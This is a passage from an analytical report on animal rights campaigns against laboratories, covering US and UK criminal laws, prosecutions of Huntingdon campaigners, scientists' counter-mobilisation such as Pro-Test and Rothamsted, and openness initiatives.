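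A separate campaign against a farm that bred guinea pigs for laboratories provides the clearest evidence that British activists cared about more than immediate success. In 2004 activists dug up the body of an owner's mother-in-law and refused to return it until the breeding stopped. The owners eventually gave in, but people were disgusted. Dave called the tactic a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term. Activists in Britain did not repeat it, but in 2009 activists in Switzerland campaigning against Huntingdon's customers desecrated the family grave of Daniel Vasella, the head of the drug company Novartis, and stole the urn with his mother's ashes.

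But these brakes did little to protect researchers from fear. Many activists defined violence as harm to a living body, so they could burn a car outside a family's house and still call themselves nonviolent. Those who wanted to go further could use another name, as the Animal Rights Militia did, and leave the Front's reputation intact. Busher and colleagues also acknowledge that luck, as much as care, sometimes prevented deaths. The same was true in California, which their study did not cover. The people who attacked Feldheim's house while his children were asleep can't have taken every precaution against harming them.

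Scientists also could not tell which threats were serious. In 2003 Jerry Vlasak, an American activist, told a conference that killing perhaps five to fifteen researchers could save millions of animals. Nobody acted on this, and Busher and colleagues suggest that such remarks may have been meant only to intimidate, but researchers who had already found strangers at their front door could hardly assume the threats were empty.

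Police pressure seems to have had opposite effects on activists. *The Unintended Consequences* (Ellefsen, 2021), a further study of the Huntingdon dispute, found that the crackdown discouraged lawful protest, radicalised some activists and at times made things worse for the company. Dave argued that if police would arrest people for shouting outside a laboratory, activists might as well do something more serious. By the campaign's last years, though, fear of prison had driven many people away, and those who remained were asking why they had lost.

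Several activists concluded that they had neglected the public. "You now need the public opinion behind you if you want to achieve something," an activist called Paul told Ellefsen and Busher. Many turned to promoting veganism or campaigning against meat and dairy farms. Others took up "open rescue", in which activists remove animals without hiding their faces and are prepared to defend their actions in court. Activists took the three dogs from Ridglan Farms this way in 2017.

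## How did governments use criminal law against laboratory protesters?

Courts in the United States and Britain sent animal rights campaigners to prison for years, while most anti-nuclear protesters at Livermore were released within days or weeks. Both countries also passed laws specifically to protect animal research, but prosecutors relied heavily on older offences such as stalking and blackmail to win the longest sentences. It is hard to show that the special laws did much to reduce attacks.

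### The first American law

Burning a laboratory or stealing its animals was already a crime in every American state. According to the *AEPA Report to Congress August 1993*, Congress made some of these attacks federal crimes too in 1992, in response to what many people saw as rapid growth in animal rights violence.

The Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 covered anyone who travelled interstate, or used the mail or another interstate facility, to cause "physical disruption" to an animal enterprise. The offence also required that the person intentionally steal, damage or cause the loss of the enterprise's property, and cause more than $10,000 of economic damage. Congress called this "animal enterprise terrorism", but the maximum sentence was one year in prison unless someone was seriously hurt or killed.

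Two months after the Animal Enterprise Protection Act passed, Kaufman (1992) reported in *Scientists Doubtful About New Law Aiming To Protect Animal Research Facilities* that scientists who had been victims of arson and burglary doubted it would stop the violence. One such scientist later complained in *The Animal Enterprise Protection Act*, published by NAIA, a group that defends the use of animals, that prosecutors had largely ignored the law.

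The act also protected property much better than people. Gekas (1993), in *Animal Enterprise Protection Act Amendment*, told the House of Representatives that extremists had begun to attack individuals and that the original law did not thoroughly cover such attacks. In 2002 Congress made the law easier to use by removing the $10,000 threshold from the definition of the offence and grading the penalties instead, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Congress did not fully address Gekas's complaint until 2006.

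### What the 2006 act prohibits

The *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) replaced the earlier offence and is now section 43 of title 18 of the US Code. To convict, prosecutors must still prove that the defendant used something that crosses state lines, such as the mail, and that the defendant's purpose was to damage or interfere with the operations of an animal enterprise. Congress defined that term broadly to include universities, drug companies, farms, pet shops, furriers and rodeos.

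Interfering with an animal enterprise is a crime only if the defendant, in connection with that purpose, also intentionally damages property or causes its loss, or intentionally puts a person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury to themselves or to a close relative or partner. Attempting or conspiring to do either is also enough. The fear must result from a "course of conduct" of at least two acts, which can include threats, vandalism, trespass, harassment and intimidation. A group that repeatedly threatened a researcher at home could therefore break the law without damaging anything.

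The act also protects the property of anyone with "a connection to, relationship with, or transactions with" an animal enterprise. That wording fits the secondary targets of the Huntingdon campaign, such as banks and insurance brokers. Congress did not define "connection", so it is unclear how remote a business's link to an animal enterprise can be and still count.

The maximum sentence depends on the financial loss or the harm to people, whichever is worse.

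| Economic damage | Harm to people | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| None, or up to $10,000 | No injury and no reasonable fear of serious injury or death | 1 year |
| More than $10,000, up to $100,000 | Reasonable fear of serious injury or death, but no injury | 5 years |
| More than $100,000 | Substantial injury | 10 years |
| More than $1 million | Serious injury | 20 years |
| Any amount | Death | Life |

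Economic damage includes lost profits, the cost of repeating a ruined experiment and any increase in costs caused by threats or harassment. If a company hires guards after a threat, the expense may therefore increase the maximum sentence of the person who made the threat. The definition excludes losses from a lawful boycott, or from any other lawful reaction to the disclosure of information about the enterprise, such as customers leaving a laboratory because of an undercover film.

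Another clause exempts expression protected by the First Amendment, including peaceful picketing. This adds little legal protection, because Congress could not have banned such expression anyway, but a defendant can cite it in court.

### The Huntingdon campaigners' trial

The best-known American prosecution predated the 2006 act. On 2 March 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted six activists and the American branch of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty of conspiring to violate the earlier law. It also convicted the organisation and three of the activists of stalking. Kevin Kjonaas received the longest sentence, six years, and Lauren Gazzola received 52 months. The other four received between one and four years, according to the Third Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009).

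Much of the evidence came from the group's website. There the group published the names and addresses of people connected with Huntingdon and celebrated attacks on their homes, usually with a disclaimer that anonymous activists had carried them out. Sally Dillenback, an executive at the insurance broker Marsh, found her children's names and school on the site. She later received an email asking how she would feel if someone cut open her son and filled him with poison.

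The website also organised what the group called electronic civil disobedience, in which supporters overwhelmed a company's computers, telephones and fax machines. One method was to fax black paper until the machine ran out of ink. Prosecutors put the cost of two computer crashes at $465,000, most of it in lost business.

The activists argued on appeal that this was political speech and that they were not responsible for what strangers did after reading it. Under American law, the government can punish someone for encouraging a crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. It can also punish a "true threat", but not political exaggeration.

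In October 2009 the court upheld the convictions by two votes to one, but it found that much of the website was lawful. The group could report past crimes and organise demonstrations at employees' homes within the limits of court injunctions. It could also reprint a list of "Top 20 Terror Tactics", because nothing suggested that it planned to use them imminently. But it had no right to tell supporters when to attack a company's computers and give them the tools. The judges also found true threats, because Gazzola had stood outside a man's home and threatened to burn it down, and protesters had displayed photographs of Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, after his beating.

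The hardest case was that of Joshua Harper, who was sentenced to three years in prison. The judges acknowledged that his "personal conduct does not cross the line of illegality" and that they could not punish him for his speeches alone, but they treated the speeches as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy. In one speech he had explained how to send black faxes. He had also organised a branch in Seattle and discussed strategy with Kjonaas.

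Harper's lawyer, Peter Goldberger, accused the government of "prosecuting the loud leaders" for crimes they were not committing themselves (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute*, 2009). The objection is fair in Harper's case but describes Gazzola's poorly. An organiser who praises militant tactics could reasonably conclude from Harper's sentence that it is dangerous to work closely with people who break the law, even if the organiser does not break it.

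The dissenting judge, D. Michael Fisher, agreed that the law was constitutional but thought the prosecution had not proved a conspiracy to violate it. At the time, the law protected only property used by an animal enterprise, and the campaigners had spent much of their effort on other companies. The majority replied that they attacked those companies in order to disrupt Huntingdon, and that prosecutors had used the stalking and telecommunications laws to punish the conduct towards outsiders. Those ordinary laws therefore already covered some of the conduct that the 2006 act was meant to reach.

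### Can a law frighten lawful protesters?

Civil liberties lawyers worried that the 2006 act would have a chilling effect, with people giving up lawful protest for fear of prosecution. The act punishes people for damaging a business, and a successful picket also costs a business money, so a cautious person might not want to rely on a prosecutor to distinguish lost customers from property damage.

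In March 2009, in an early test of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, a federal grand jury in California indicted Joseph Buddenberg and three others over demonstrations at the homes of researchers from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. The defendants asked Judge Ronald Whyte to strike down the act because it could reach protected speech. Whyte refused in an order reprinted by Georgetown Law (2009). He said a lawful picketer could not violate the provision they were charged under, because it required an intention to make someone fear death or serious injury, and he found it hard to imagine protected speech that would meet that requirement. He declined to decide whether the clause on property damage was too broad, because the four were not charged under it.

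Nine months later Whyte dismissed the case for a different reason. The indictment mostly repeated the words of the statute, and one of its two charges covered ten months and fifteen counties without identifying a victim or describing what any defendant had done. Prosecutors had given the defence more than 3,000 pages of documents and a list of eight incidents, but Whyte ruled that these could not repair the indictment, because a grand jury has to approve the facts behind a charge. He thought precision mattered especially here because, as he wrote in his *Order Dismissing Indictment Without Prejudice* (2010), such conduct could range from crime to political protest, which is "at the very core" of what the First Amendment protects.

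The ruling allowed prosecutors to file a better indictment, but they did not. Still, four people had spent sixteen months facing federal charges that carried up to five years in prison. That could discourage others from demonstrating at people's homes.

Five activists, including Gazzola, who had by then served her sentence, then challenged the act without waiting to be charged. A federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed their case, *Blum v. Holder*, in March 2013, according to JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses challenge to animal rights protest law* (2013). The following year, the First Circuit appeals court agreed that they had no standing, the legal right to bring a case, because their fear of prosecution was too speculative. The government had told the court that it did not intend to prosecute the lawful protests they had in mind.

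Protesters who stay at home for fear of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act cannot easily challenge it in court. Those charged under it can, but they have usually done something that the government may clearly punish. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit upheld the act in an appeal by Kevin Johnson and Tyler Lang, who had released about 2,000 mink from a fur farm in Illinois. The court rejected their arguments that the act was too broad, too vague and unfair in labelling them terrorists.

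The courts' reading of the act is persuasive, since a conviction does require much more than an unpopular picket. But the courts in these cases didn't measure how many people the act has scared out of protesting, and they could interpret it without doing so.

Buddenberg eventually went to prison under the act for a different offense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Joseph Buddenberg* (2015) charged him and Nicole Kissane with conspiracy over a plan that involved freeing mink from fur farms, and both pleaded guilty. The law has therefore worked better against people who opened cages on farms than against people who demonstrated at scientists' homes.

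### Injunctions and blackmail in Britain

British companies often went to the civil courts first. In 2003 Huntingdon obtained an injunction, a court order restricting protest around its sites and its employees' homes, under a 1997 harassment law that Parliament had passed largely to deal with stalkers. A company needs less proof for an injunction than a prosecutor needs for a conviction, and does not have to wait for the police. A protester who disobeys the order can go to prison for contempt of court, so the injunction in effect works like a criminal law.

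Companies still use this method. The High Court's *MBR Acres Limited & Ors v John Curtin* concerns protests at a site in Cambridgeshire that breeds beagles for laboratories. The judge heard a month of evidence in 2023, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide when an injunction can bind people not yet identified. That question matters at a protest camp because the people at the gate keep changing.

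Parliament added new offences in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. Section 145 makes it a crime to harm an animal research organisation by using unlawful acts, or threats of them, to make someone break off or refuse a contract. An activist who smashes a cleaning company's windows to make it drop a laboratory commits this offence, but one who merely persuades the company to leave does not, even if the company breaks its contract. Section 146 covers threats against people because of their connection with animal research. The other sections set a maximum sentence of five years, define the organisations protected and let ministers extend the protection to others.

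Prosecutors obtained longer sentences by using a much older offence, blackmail, which carries up to fourteen years. They applied it to the campaign's demand that companies abandon Huntingdon or face further attacks. In January 2009 a court in Winchester sentenced seven campaigners against Huntingdon to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Heather Nicholson received eleven years, and Greg and Natasha Avery nine each. Three people behind the campaign against the guinea pig farm had received twelve years each in 2006, also for blackmail.

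So prosecutors did not need the 2005 act to get the organisers long prison sentences. The act was more useful against people who played a smaller part, because prosecutors did not have to prove that those people had joined a blackmail plot.

### Laboratories as national infrastructure

In February 2026 British ministers gave laboratories a different kind of protection by using their power to add the life sciences to the list of "key national infrastructure" in the *Public Order Act 2023*. The original list included transport, energy and newspaper printing. Section 7 of the Act makes it an offence to interfere with the use or operation of such infrastructure, intentionally or recklessly, unless the defendant proves a reasonable excuse.

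The new category covers infrastructure used mainly for pharmaceutical research or for making medicines. It also covers anything used in connection with licensed animal experiments, according to *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, published by Understanding Animal Research, which supports such research. Significant delay counts as interference, and the maximum sentence is a year in prison.

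Ministers argued that the country needed the sector in a pandemic. They told a Commons committee that it employed more than 350,000 people and had an annual turnover of almost £150 billion, according to Hansard (2025). A minister told the Lords that protesters had deliberately disrupted supply chains and threatened the country's ability to make vaccines, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary records.

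Human Rights Watch's *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests, Including Some Against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2026) objected that the wording was vague and could lead to prison for people protesting near a wide range of sites. The objection has some force, because the offence requires much less than the 2005 law does. Someone who delays deliveries by sitting in the road outside a laboratory may have interfered with its operation without threatening anyone or breaking anything.

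The regulations took effect on 12 February. Almost a month later, a Home Office minister said guidance for the police would follow shortly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Order Offences* (2026). The law firm Bates Wells reported that police have already used the new power to arrest two protesters outside MBR Acres, the beagle breeder.

The High Court has allowed two challenges to the regulations to proceed. One is from the charity Animal Aid, which says the regulations threaten peaceful advocacy. According to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*, the charity argues that Parliament meant the list to cover only infrastructure "essential to national life", and that ministers consulted the industry but no animal rights groups. The other is from Lawyers for Animals and Sole Iriart, a campaigner with a protest camp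 outside MBR Acres. Bates Wells reported that the court called their claim "arguable and, in any event, a matter of public interest". Permission to proceed means only that the claims deserve a full hearing, and the regulations remain in force until then.

### Did the laws reduce attacks?

In California, some of the worst attacks came after Congress passed the 2006 act. Of six attacks at researchers' homes, only the failed firebombing aimed at Lynn Fairbanks came earlier, five months before the act passed. The other five began with the flooding of Edythe London's house and ended with the burning of David Jentsch's car, a few weeks after the FBI arrested Buddenberg and his co-defendants.

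These are only the best-known incidents at two campuses, and there might have been more without the law. But they show that a maximum sentence of twenty years or life did not immediately deter the people most willing to endanger a family.

One likely reason is that many attackers did not expect the police to identify them. Investigators identified only one of the three masked men who beat Brian Cass. Longer sentences do little to deter people who expect to get away with it, but do more to deter organisers, who have to recruit, speak in public and run a website. The Huntingdon trial removed such organisers in the United States, as the blackmail trials did in Britain.

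Attacks in Britain declined in the 2000s. The drug industry's count of protests and other actions at people's homes rose for two years after 2001, then began to fall in 2004, before the new offences took effect in July 2005. The injunctions came earlier and probably explain part of the fall. The government had set up a national police unit for animal rights extremism in 2004, and detectives spent years gathering evidence for the mass arrests of 2007. Because these measures overlapped, the incident counts cannot show how much the 2005 act contributed.

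Ellefsen found that the crackdown also discouraged lawful protest and radicalised some activists. A fall in the number of incidents may therefore hide both a loss of peaceful protest and a few attackers who have become more determined.

### Why there was no Livermore terrorism law

People who blockaded Livermore faced only minor charges, such as jaywalking. Even in 1983, when the court was tougher, most of those who refused probation were free after about two weeks.

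The difference came mainly from what the two groups did. Livermore's blockaders announced their plans and waited for the police to arrest them, so the county did not need the FBI to identify them. They also threatened nobody. If they had blockaded an animal laboratory in the same way, the 2006 act would probably not have applied, because sitting in a road does not damage property or make anyone reasonably fear for their life.

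Anti-nuclear activists who damaged property could face serious charges. In 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two companions cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, painted slogans and splashed blood on a building that stored uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage, and a judge sentenced Rice to almost three years in prison and the others to more than five. An appeal court overturned the sabotage convictions in 2015, after the three had spent about two years in prison. Prosecutors did not need a new law, because federal law already banned sabotage of defence sites and trespassing at nuclear sites.

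Animal researchers had no such protection. They were scattered across universities, companies and farms, and had to rely on local police, who might not recognise a campaign that crossed state lines. They also had many allies. A law that covers rodeos and furriers as well as cancer laboratories looks like the work of a broad coalition of industries. A weapons laboratory could instead ask the government, which owned it, for more guards.

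Violence alone does not explain why Congress singled out the animal rights movement. The Wisconsin bombing of 1970 killed a physicist, while no animal rights attack in the United States has killed anyone. Yet the explosives law that Congress passed that October protected any institution that received federal money, and it did not mention military research or the antiwar movement. In 1994, after blockades, arson and a murder, Congress also passed a law to protect people who worked at abortion clinics. That law bans blocking a clinic's entrance, which the animal enterprise laws do not. But its title does not mention terrorism, and a first nonviolent blockade carries at most six months in prison.

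## When did scientists organise against protesters, and what did it achieve?

Scientists have occasionally answered protesters with their own marches, petitions and videos, usually after activists attacked a laboratory or threatened to. This counter-mobilization, or organised public action by a protest's targets and their supporters, seems to have made scientists at Oxford and elsewhere more willing to defend their work under their own names. It is much harder to show that it saved any of their projects, because courts, police and governments were also protecting them.

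### Why some targets win

In *Fighting back* (1993), the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared three animal rights campaigns against experiments. The earliest was Henry Spira's campaign of 1976–77 against cat research at the American Museum of Natural History. That campaign and another in 1987–88 stopped the research they targeted, but one in 1988–89 failed. Jasper and Poulsen looked for an explanation in the organisations under attack, which they thought other scholars had overlooked.

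A target may be vulnerable before anyone protests against it, because it does something unpopular or because its own people are divided. The museum, for example, was experimenting on cats, and most people were surprised to learn that it did any experiments at all. A target can also make things worse by responding badly once a protest starts. The University of Pennsylvania's attempt to control what its professors did with a recording of their own discussion might be a small example.

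Jasper and Poulsen's remaining factor is whether the target has organised allies. A laboratory facing its first protest has to improvise, but one with allies that have already faced protests can get advice and is less likely to blunder. The two sociologists concluded that a growing movement provokes its targets to organise, so it may win less often as it becomes larger and more visible.

The failed campaign was probably the one against addiction experiments on monkeys at New York University, since Jasper and Poulsen cite an activist brochure about animals "enslaved at NYU". If so, the university's victory was incomplete. According to Animal People's *Research* (1994), such experiments there stopped temporarily in the spring of 1994 amid allegations of animal abuse. That August the primatologist Jan Moor-Jankowski resigned from the university's animal care committee in protest at its handling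 of the allegations. Division inside the university, rather than outside protest, may have stopped the experiments.

Three campaigns are too few to test a theory with this many factors, and people tend to recognise a blunder only after the side that made it has lost. But other evidence suggests that tactics alone don't decide the result. Faunalytics' *The Efficacy Of Protest* summarises a comparison of four campaigns by one animal welfare group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The group used similar tactics in a similar political setting each time, but its success varied.

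### Cambridge gives up and Oxford builds

Two British universities tried to build laboratories for research on monkeys at about the same time, and only one succeeded. Cambridge proposed its centre in the late 1990s, at an estimated cost of £24 million. By January 2004 the estimate had reached £32 million, and the university expected a £19 million deficit over the next two years, according to The Independent's *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*. The Independent also reported that the district council had twice refused planning permission before the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, granted it. Cambridge cancelled the centre in late January 2004.

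The university said it made the decision because of cost, while some people called it a victory for the activists. Both explanations could be right, because part of the extra cost was for protecting the building from activists. Nancy Rothwell, who chaired a group representing British bioscientists on animal research, called the decision understandable. Cambridge would have had to keep paying for security after the centre opened, and its neighbours would have had to live with the protests.

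Cambridge had made itself vulnerable in ways that fit Jasper and Poulsen's account. Its own financial watchdog complained that the planners had not said the centre would involve primates. The site was on the same road as Huntingdon Life Sciences, which already drew protesters. Colin Blakemore, who led the Medical Research Council, said in Fazackerley's *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (2004) that the university should never have tried to build there.

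Cambridge's scientists also said very little. Tipu Aziz, a neurosurgeon, and John Stein, a physiologist, both studied monkeys at Oxford. In *Animal testing* (Yogeshwar, Aziz and Stein, 2011), they wrote that no scientist who might have used the Cambridge centre dared to defend it in public. Others did, including Ray Tallis, a professor of geriatric medicine in Manchester. He welcomed the centre's approval in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists. Tallis had less to fear because he had never experimented on animals.

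A week after Cambridge withdrew, Oxford confirmed that it was building its own animal laboratory, as Times Higher Education's *Oxford to build animal facility* (2004) reported. Oxford was in a stronger position than Cambridge because it already had planning permission and builders had started work in 2003. The laboratory would also bring together more than 100 existing projects from around the university, and monkeys would make up less than 0.5% of its animals.

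In July 2004, though, the contractor Walter Lilly gave up the £18 million job, and work stopped for 16 months. Its parent company said only that it and Oxford had agreed to part, according to Philip Hunter's *Activists halt Oxford lab*, but most observers blamed intimidation.

That November Oxford obtained a High Court injunction. Building magazine reported that it kept named activists and groups 50 yards from the site and from contractors' premises, and 100 yards from the homes of the people it protected. Protesters could still demonstrate near the site once a week. The government drafted tougher laws and provided extra security. Builders were back at work by the end of November 2005, and the laboratory opened three years later. Dolgin (2008), in *Oxford opens animal lab*, described a wooden fence topped with barbed wire around the building.

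The two cases are similar enough to compare, but the comparison can't establish what caused their different outcomes. Cost and planning problems might have stopped the Cambridge centre even without protests. Oxford also benefited from coming second, because Cambridge's withdrawal had led scientists to lobby hard for a new law, and ministers probably did not want to lose another laboratory.

### A teenager with a piece of card

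In January 2006, about two months after construction resumed, 16-year-old Laurie Pycroft came across a demonstration in Oxford against the laboratory. He made a sign that read "Support Progress – Build the Oxford Lab!" and stood nearby with it, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Pro-Test 10 Year Anniversary*. He then started a website called Pro-Test, and hundreds of students offered to help.

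Aziz and Stein had tried speaking out by themselves before Pycroft and the students joined them. In 2004 they told the Oxford Times that the new building would give the animals better conditions. They received death threats, and many colleagues complained that the two men were putting lives at risk.

On 25 February 2006 Pro-Test marched through Oxford, although university security staff had advised students to stay away. Aziz and Stein counted more than 800 supporters, and Speaking of Research's *Pro-Test* (2016) put the number at around 1,000. A rival march that day by SPEAK, the group campaigning against the laboratory, drew a little over 200 people. In *Don't be cowed over vital work that saves lives* (2006), Pycroft wrote that until then the public had heard "little more than a deafening silence" from supporters of animal research.

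Pro-Test can't have got the building restarted, because Pincock (2005), in *Oxford resumes building animal lab*, had reported the restart before Pycroft picked up his sign. Supporters' accounts can suggest otherwise, and Aziz and Stein's article places the restart after the march, towards the end of 2006. Tom Holder, an Oxford student who joined Pro-Test, believed that the rallies helped persuade the government and police to take extremists seriously. But according to Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* (2014), Parliament had passed its tougher law the year before the rallies. At most, the march made it harder for the university or ministers to back out later, and neither seems to have been planning to.

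The march probably did more to encourage scientists than to get the new laboratory built. Holder recalled that a second rally four months later attracted many more scientists because they had "got over their fear". Aziz and Stein also persuaded the university and the hospital to let a BBC documentary crew film in their animal laboratories. Both institutions had objected, which fits Holder's complaint that Oxford's managers hardly ever explained why they wanted the new laboratory.

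Speaking out was also becoming safer for reasons unrelated to Pro-Test. The courts imprisoned many of the most dangerous activists, and violent attacks in Britain almost stopped. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, a review of how laboratories communicate, attributes the change mainly to public disgust at the grave robbery in the guinea pig campaign and to the 2005 law. On that account, scientists became more open because they were safer.

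Ranga Yogeshwar, a German science presenter, doubted that publicity was wise. In his half of the article with Aziz and Stein, he argued that on television a monkey's screech drowns out any justification, and that scientists should make their case in print or to politicians. Aziz and Stein thought their documentary had started a proper national discussion. But they had an unusually strong case, because their work on monkeys had contributed to brain surgery for Parkinson's disease, and grateful patients were willing to say so. A scientist doing basic research might have found Yogeshwar's advice more sensible.

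Barker (2006), in *Pro-Test, anti-complexity*, found the arguments against Pycroft unconvincing but worried that movements often present issues in ways that make measured debate difficult. A scientist with doubts about some experiments might feel as awkward marching with Pro-Test as with SPEAK.

### Los Angeles

Holder took the idea to the United States, where he founded Speaking of Research. After activists burned David Jentsch's car in March 2009, Jentsch organised a rally for animal research at UCLA, with Holder's help. Dario Ringach had given up his work on monkeys there three years earlier, when researchers had no such campaign to join.

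Jentsch continued his research, but probably not because of the rally, since he had already decided to resist when he organised it. The rally may have mattered more to colleagues who were still undecided. Support also has to come early, which it did not for Nikos Logothetis in Germany.

Holder helped Italian scientists hold a similar demonstration in June 2013. Two months earlier, activists had occupied an animal laboratory at the University of Milan for 12 hours, taken about 100 mice and rabbits, and mixed up the cage labels to ruin the experiments.

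### The wheat at Rothamsted

The same approach spread to plant science in 2012. Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in Hertfordshire, was growing wheat genetically modified to give off a chemical that aphids release when a predator attacks. Its scientists hoped the smell would drive aphids away and attract the wasps that kill them, so that farmers could spray less. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" the field on 27 May, meaning that it would destroy the crop.

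Activists had wrecked British trials of modified crops for years, often at night. This group wanted to act openly and gave two months' warning, which gave the scientists time to prepare. Eight of them signed an open letter admitting that the experiment might not work, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists appeal to cereal killers' reason* (2012). In the letter's text, published by Science Media Centre NZ, they wrote that they could not stop the protesters, "nor would we wish to see force used against you". They also appeared in a video asking the group to leave the field alone. The charity Sense About Science organised a petition that gathered more than 6,000 signatures in just over two weeks.

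Lynas (2012), in *Rothamsted's aphid-resistant wheat*, thinks the campaign worked because it shifted the debate from modified food to whether it was right to destroy an experiment before anyone knew the result. Many people disliked modified food, but far fewer approved of destroying the experiment. The institute's funder and eventually a government minister supported the scientists. It also helped that this was public research and that Rothamsted did not plan to patent the wheat.

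Both sides said they wanted a debate. Farming News reported that Take the Flour Back offered to meet the scientists "on neutral ground, with a neutral chairperson". According to Lynas, Rothamsted then booked a venue in London, but the group declined to come.

Lynas estimated that about 150 protesters came on 27 May, and police kept them away from the wheat. A smaller crowd came to support the scientists. Nesbit (2012), who was there, reported two arrests and no damage to the crop. An intruder had broken in the weekend before and damaged part of the trial, so the appeal had not persuaded everyone. The police might well have protected the field without a petition or a video, though the campaign may have kept some protesters at home.

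Lynas is not a neutral witness, because he informally advised Rothamsted in 2012 and helped organise the counter-protest. He had destroyed modified crops in the 1990s before changing his mind. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops, called the scientists' campaign a public relations exercise run by a media-savvy lobby group. Sense About Science did much of the organising, but the scientists were defending their own work against a real threat.

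The scientists finished the 2012 trial and ran two more in 2013. *The first crop plant genetically engineered to release an insect pheromone* (Bruce, Aradottir and colleagues, 2015) reported that the wheat had not worked in the field. In the laboratory, its scent had repelled three species of aphid, and a parasitic wasp had spent longer searching for aphids on the modified plants. Outdoors, the modified wheat had as many aphids as ordinary wheat, and wasps parasitised no more of them than on ordinary wheat.

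The weather may partly explain the result. Both summers were cold and wet, and aphid numbers peaked at less than one per stem, which makes a difference hard to detect. But Bruce and colleagues also suspected a flaw in the wheat's design, because it released the chemical all the time, while an aphid under attack releases it in a sudden burst. In the laboratory, aphids raised on the modified wheat for five generations reacted much less to the smell.

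Earlier research had given reason to expect this result. In *Constitutive emission of the aphid alarm pheromone*, Kunert, Reinhold and Gershenzon (2010) engineered thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, to release the same chemical constantly, and found no evidence that it protected the plants directly. Saving the trial from the protesters let the scientists find out that its supporters' hopes for the wheat were wrong, or at least premature.

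### The Concordat on Openness

By 2012 British animal researchers faced little threat of violence, but activists were targeting the companies that transported laboratory animals. That year the ferry operator Stena Line stopped carrying the animals, which closed the last commercial sea route for bringing them into the country. The science minister, David Willetts, asked the transport companies to explain themselves. According to Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, the companies replied that they saw no reason to defend animal research if scientists would not.

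Polls also showed public support falling. Fox and the charity Understanding Animal Research proposed that institutions promise to be more open, and the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research began in May 2014 with 72 signatories. Members promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, communicate better with the public and the media, give people chances to learn about the research, and report their progress every year.

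Hobson and Cruddace (2025), in *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025*, counted 129 signatories, 55 of them universities. All had a statement about animal research on their websites. Other kinds of openness were less common:

| What signatories did in 2024–25 | Number |
|---|---|
| Showed images of their animals, facilities or procedures online | 75 |
| Let visitors from outside the organisation into animal facilities | 57 |
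| Published how severe their procedures actually were | 49 |
| Published minutes of their ethical review committees | 20 |
| Showed animals that a procedure had clearly harmed | 19 |
| Let reporters into animal facilities | 6 |

Most of these figures come from the signatories themselves. Understanding Animal Research, which manages the Concordat, checks the web pages but does not audit the rest. About three-quarters of those who answered the question disagreed that the Concordat was unlikely to change their organisations. They may be right, but they were assessing their own organisations.

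Hobson and Cruddace acknowledge that many of the Concordat's signatories still find it hard to talk about the limitations of animal experiments. At a review in 2025, members decided against new compulsory requirements because they feared these would put organisations off. Eleven years after the Concordat began, they were still discussing how to measure its impact. Signatories now publish much more about their animal research than British laboratories did in the 1990s, when universities would not confirm that they kept animals, but it is unclear how much this has changed people's minds.

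Outside researchers have been more critical. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, by an international group of experts, describes "selective openness" as the norm among animal researchers. *Critiquing imaginaries of 'the public' in UK dialogue around animal research* objects that this kind of work treats the public as uninformed, all alike and fixed in its views, when people could help decide how scientists use animals.

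This openness also depends on what an institution is willing to reveal. In April 2013, while organisations were still negotiating the Concordat, the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection accused Imperial College London of poor surgery and inadequate pain relief, and released a video from the college's laboratories. Imperial commissioned an independent review and accepted all 33 of its recommendations. Imperial is now one of the thirteen signatories that the Concordat honours as "Leaders in Openness". Cambridge, another of the thirteen, publishes how many animals it uses each year.

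### What the successful campaigns had in common

At Oxford, UCLA and Rothamsted, scientists organised after an attack or a specific threat. *Clashes of Conscience* (2018), a study of counter-demonstrations across many movements, also attributes them mainly to threats. Anger at a threat is hard to sustain. A later Pro-Test march in Oxford drew only about 200 people, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. SPEAK had drawn roughly as many in February 2006.

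The scientists also had a benefit they could explain in a sentence, such as treating Parkinson's disease or spraying less insecticide. The museum researchers Spira targeted in 1976 had nothing comparable to offer.

Institutional backing took different forms. Rothamsted's scientists had the support of their employer and their funder. Oxford's managers said little in public but went to court and kept building, and the government helped with security. Cambridge had a minister's approval, but its centre was still unaffordable. The research survived in most of these cases, so they can't show how often scientists organise with all these advantages and still lose.

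Finally, some scientists had to be willing to give their names. Blakemore had done so since the 1980s, when he was a neuroscientist at Oxford and almost alone in publicly defending animal research. Activists sent him a parcel bomb and threatened to kidnap his children. When hundreds of people marched together in 2006, it was much harder for activists to single anyone out.

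## Did laboratory protests move public opinion?

There is little evidence that protests at laboratories changed many people's minds about nuclear weapons or animal experiments. Most Americans seem to have favored a nuclear freeze from the start, and the campaign gave them a chance to vote for it. Americans have become much less accepting of animal testing since 2001, but protest is only one possible reason. In experiments, people who read about extreme protests supported the protesters less, though a moderate group in the same movement could gain a little support by comparison.

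A protest can draw attention to an issue, win approval for the protesters, or persuade people to agree with their demand, and it may do one of these without the others. Someone who has never thought about laboratory monkeys might read about a firebombing, detest the bombers, and still become uneasy about the experiments. A poll would need questions about both the bombers and the experiments to detect both reactions.

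### Was the public already in favour of a freeze?

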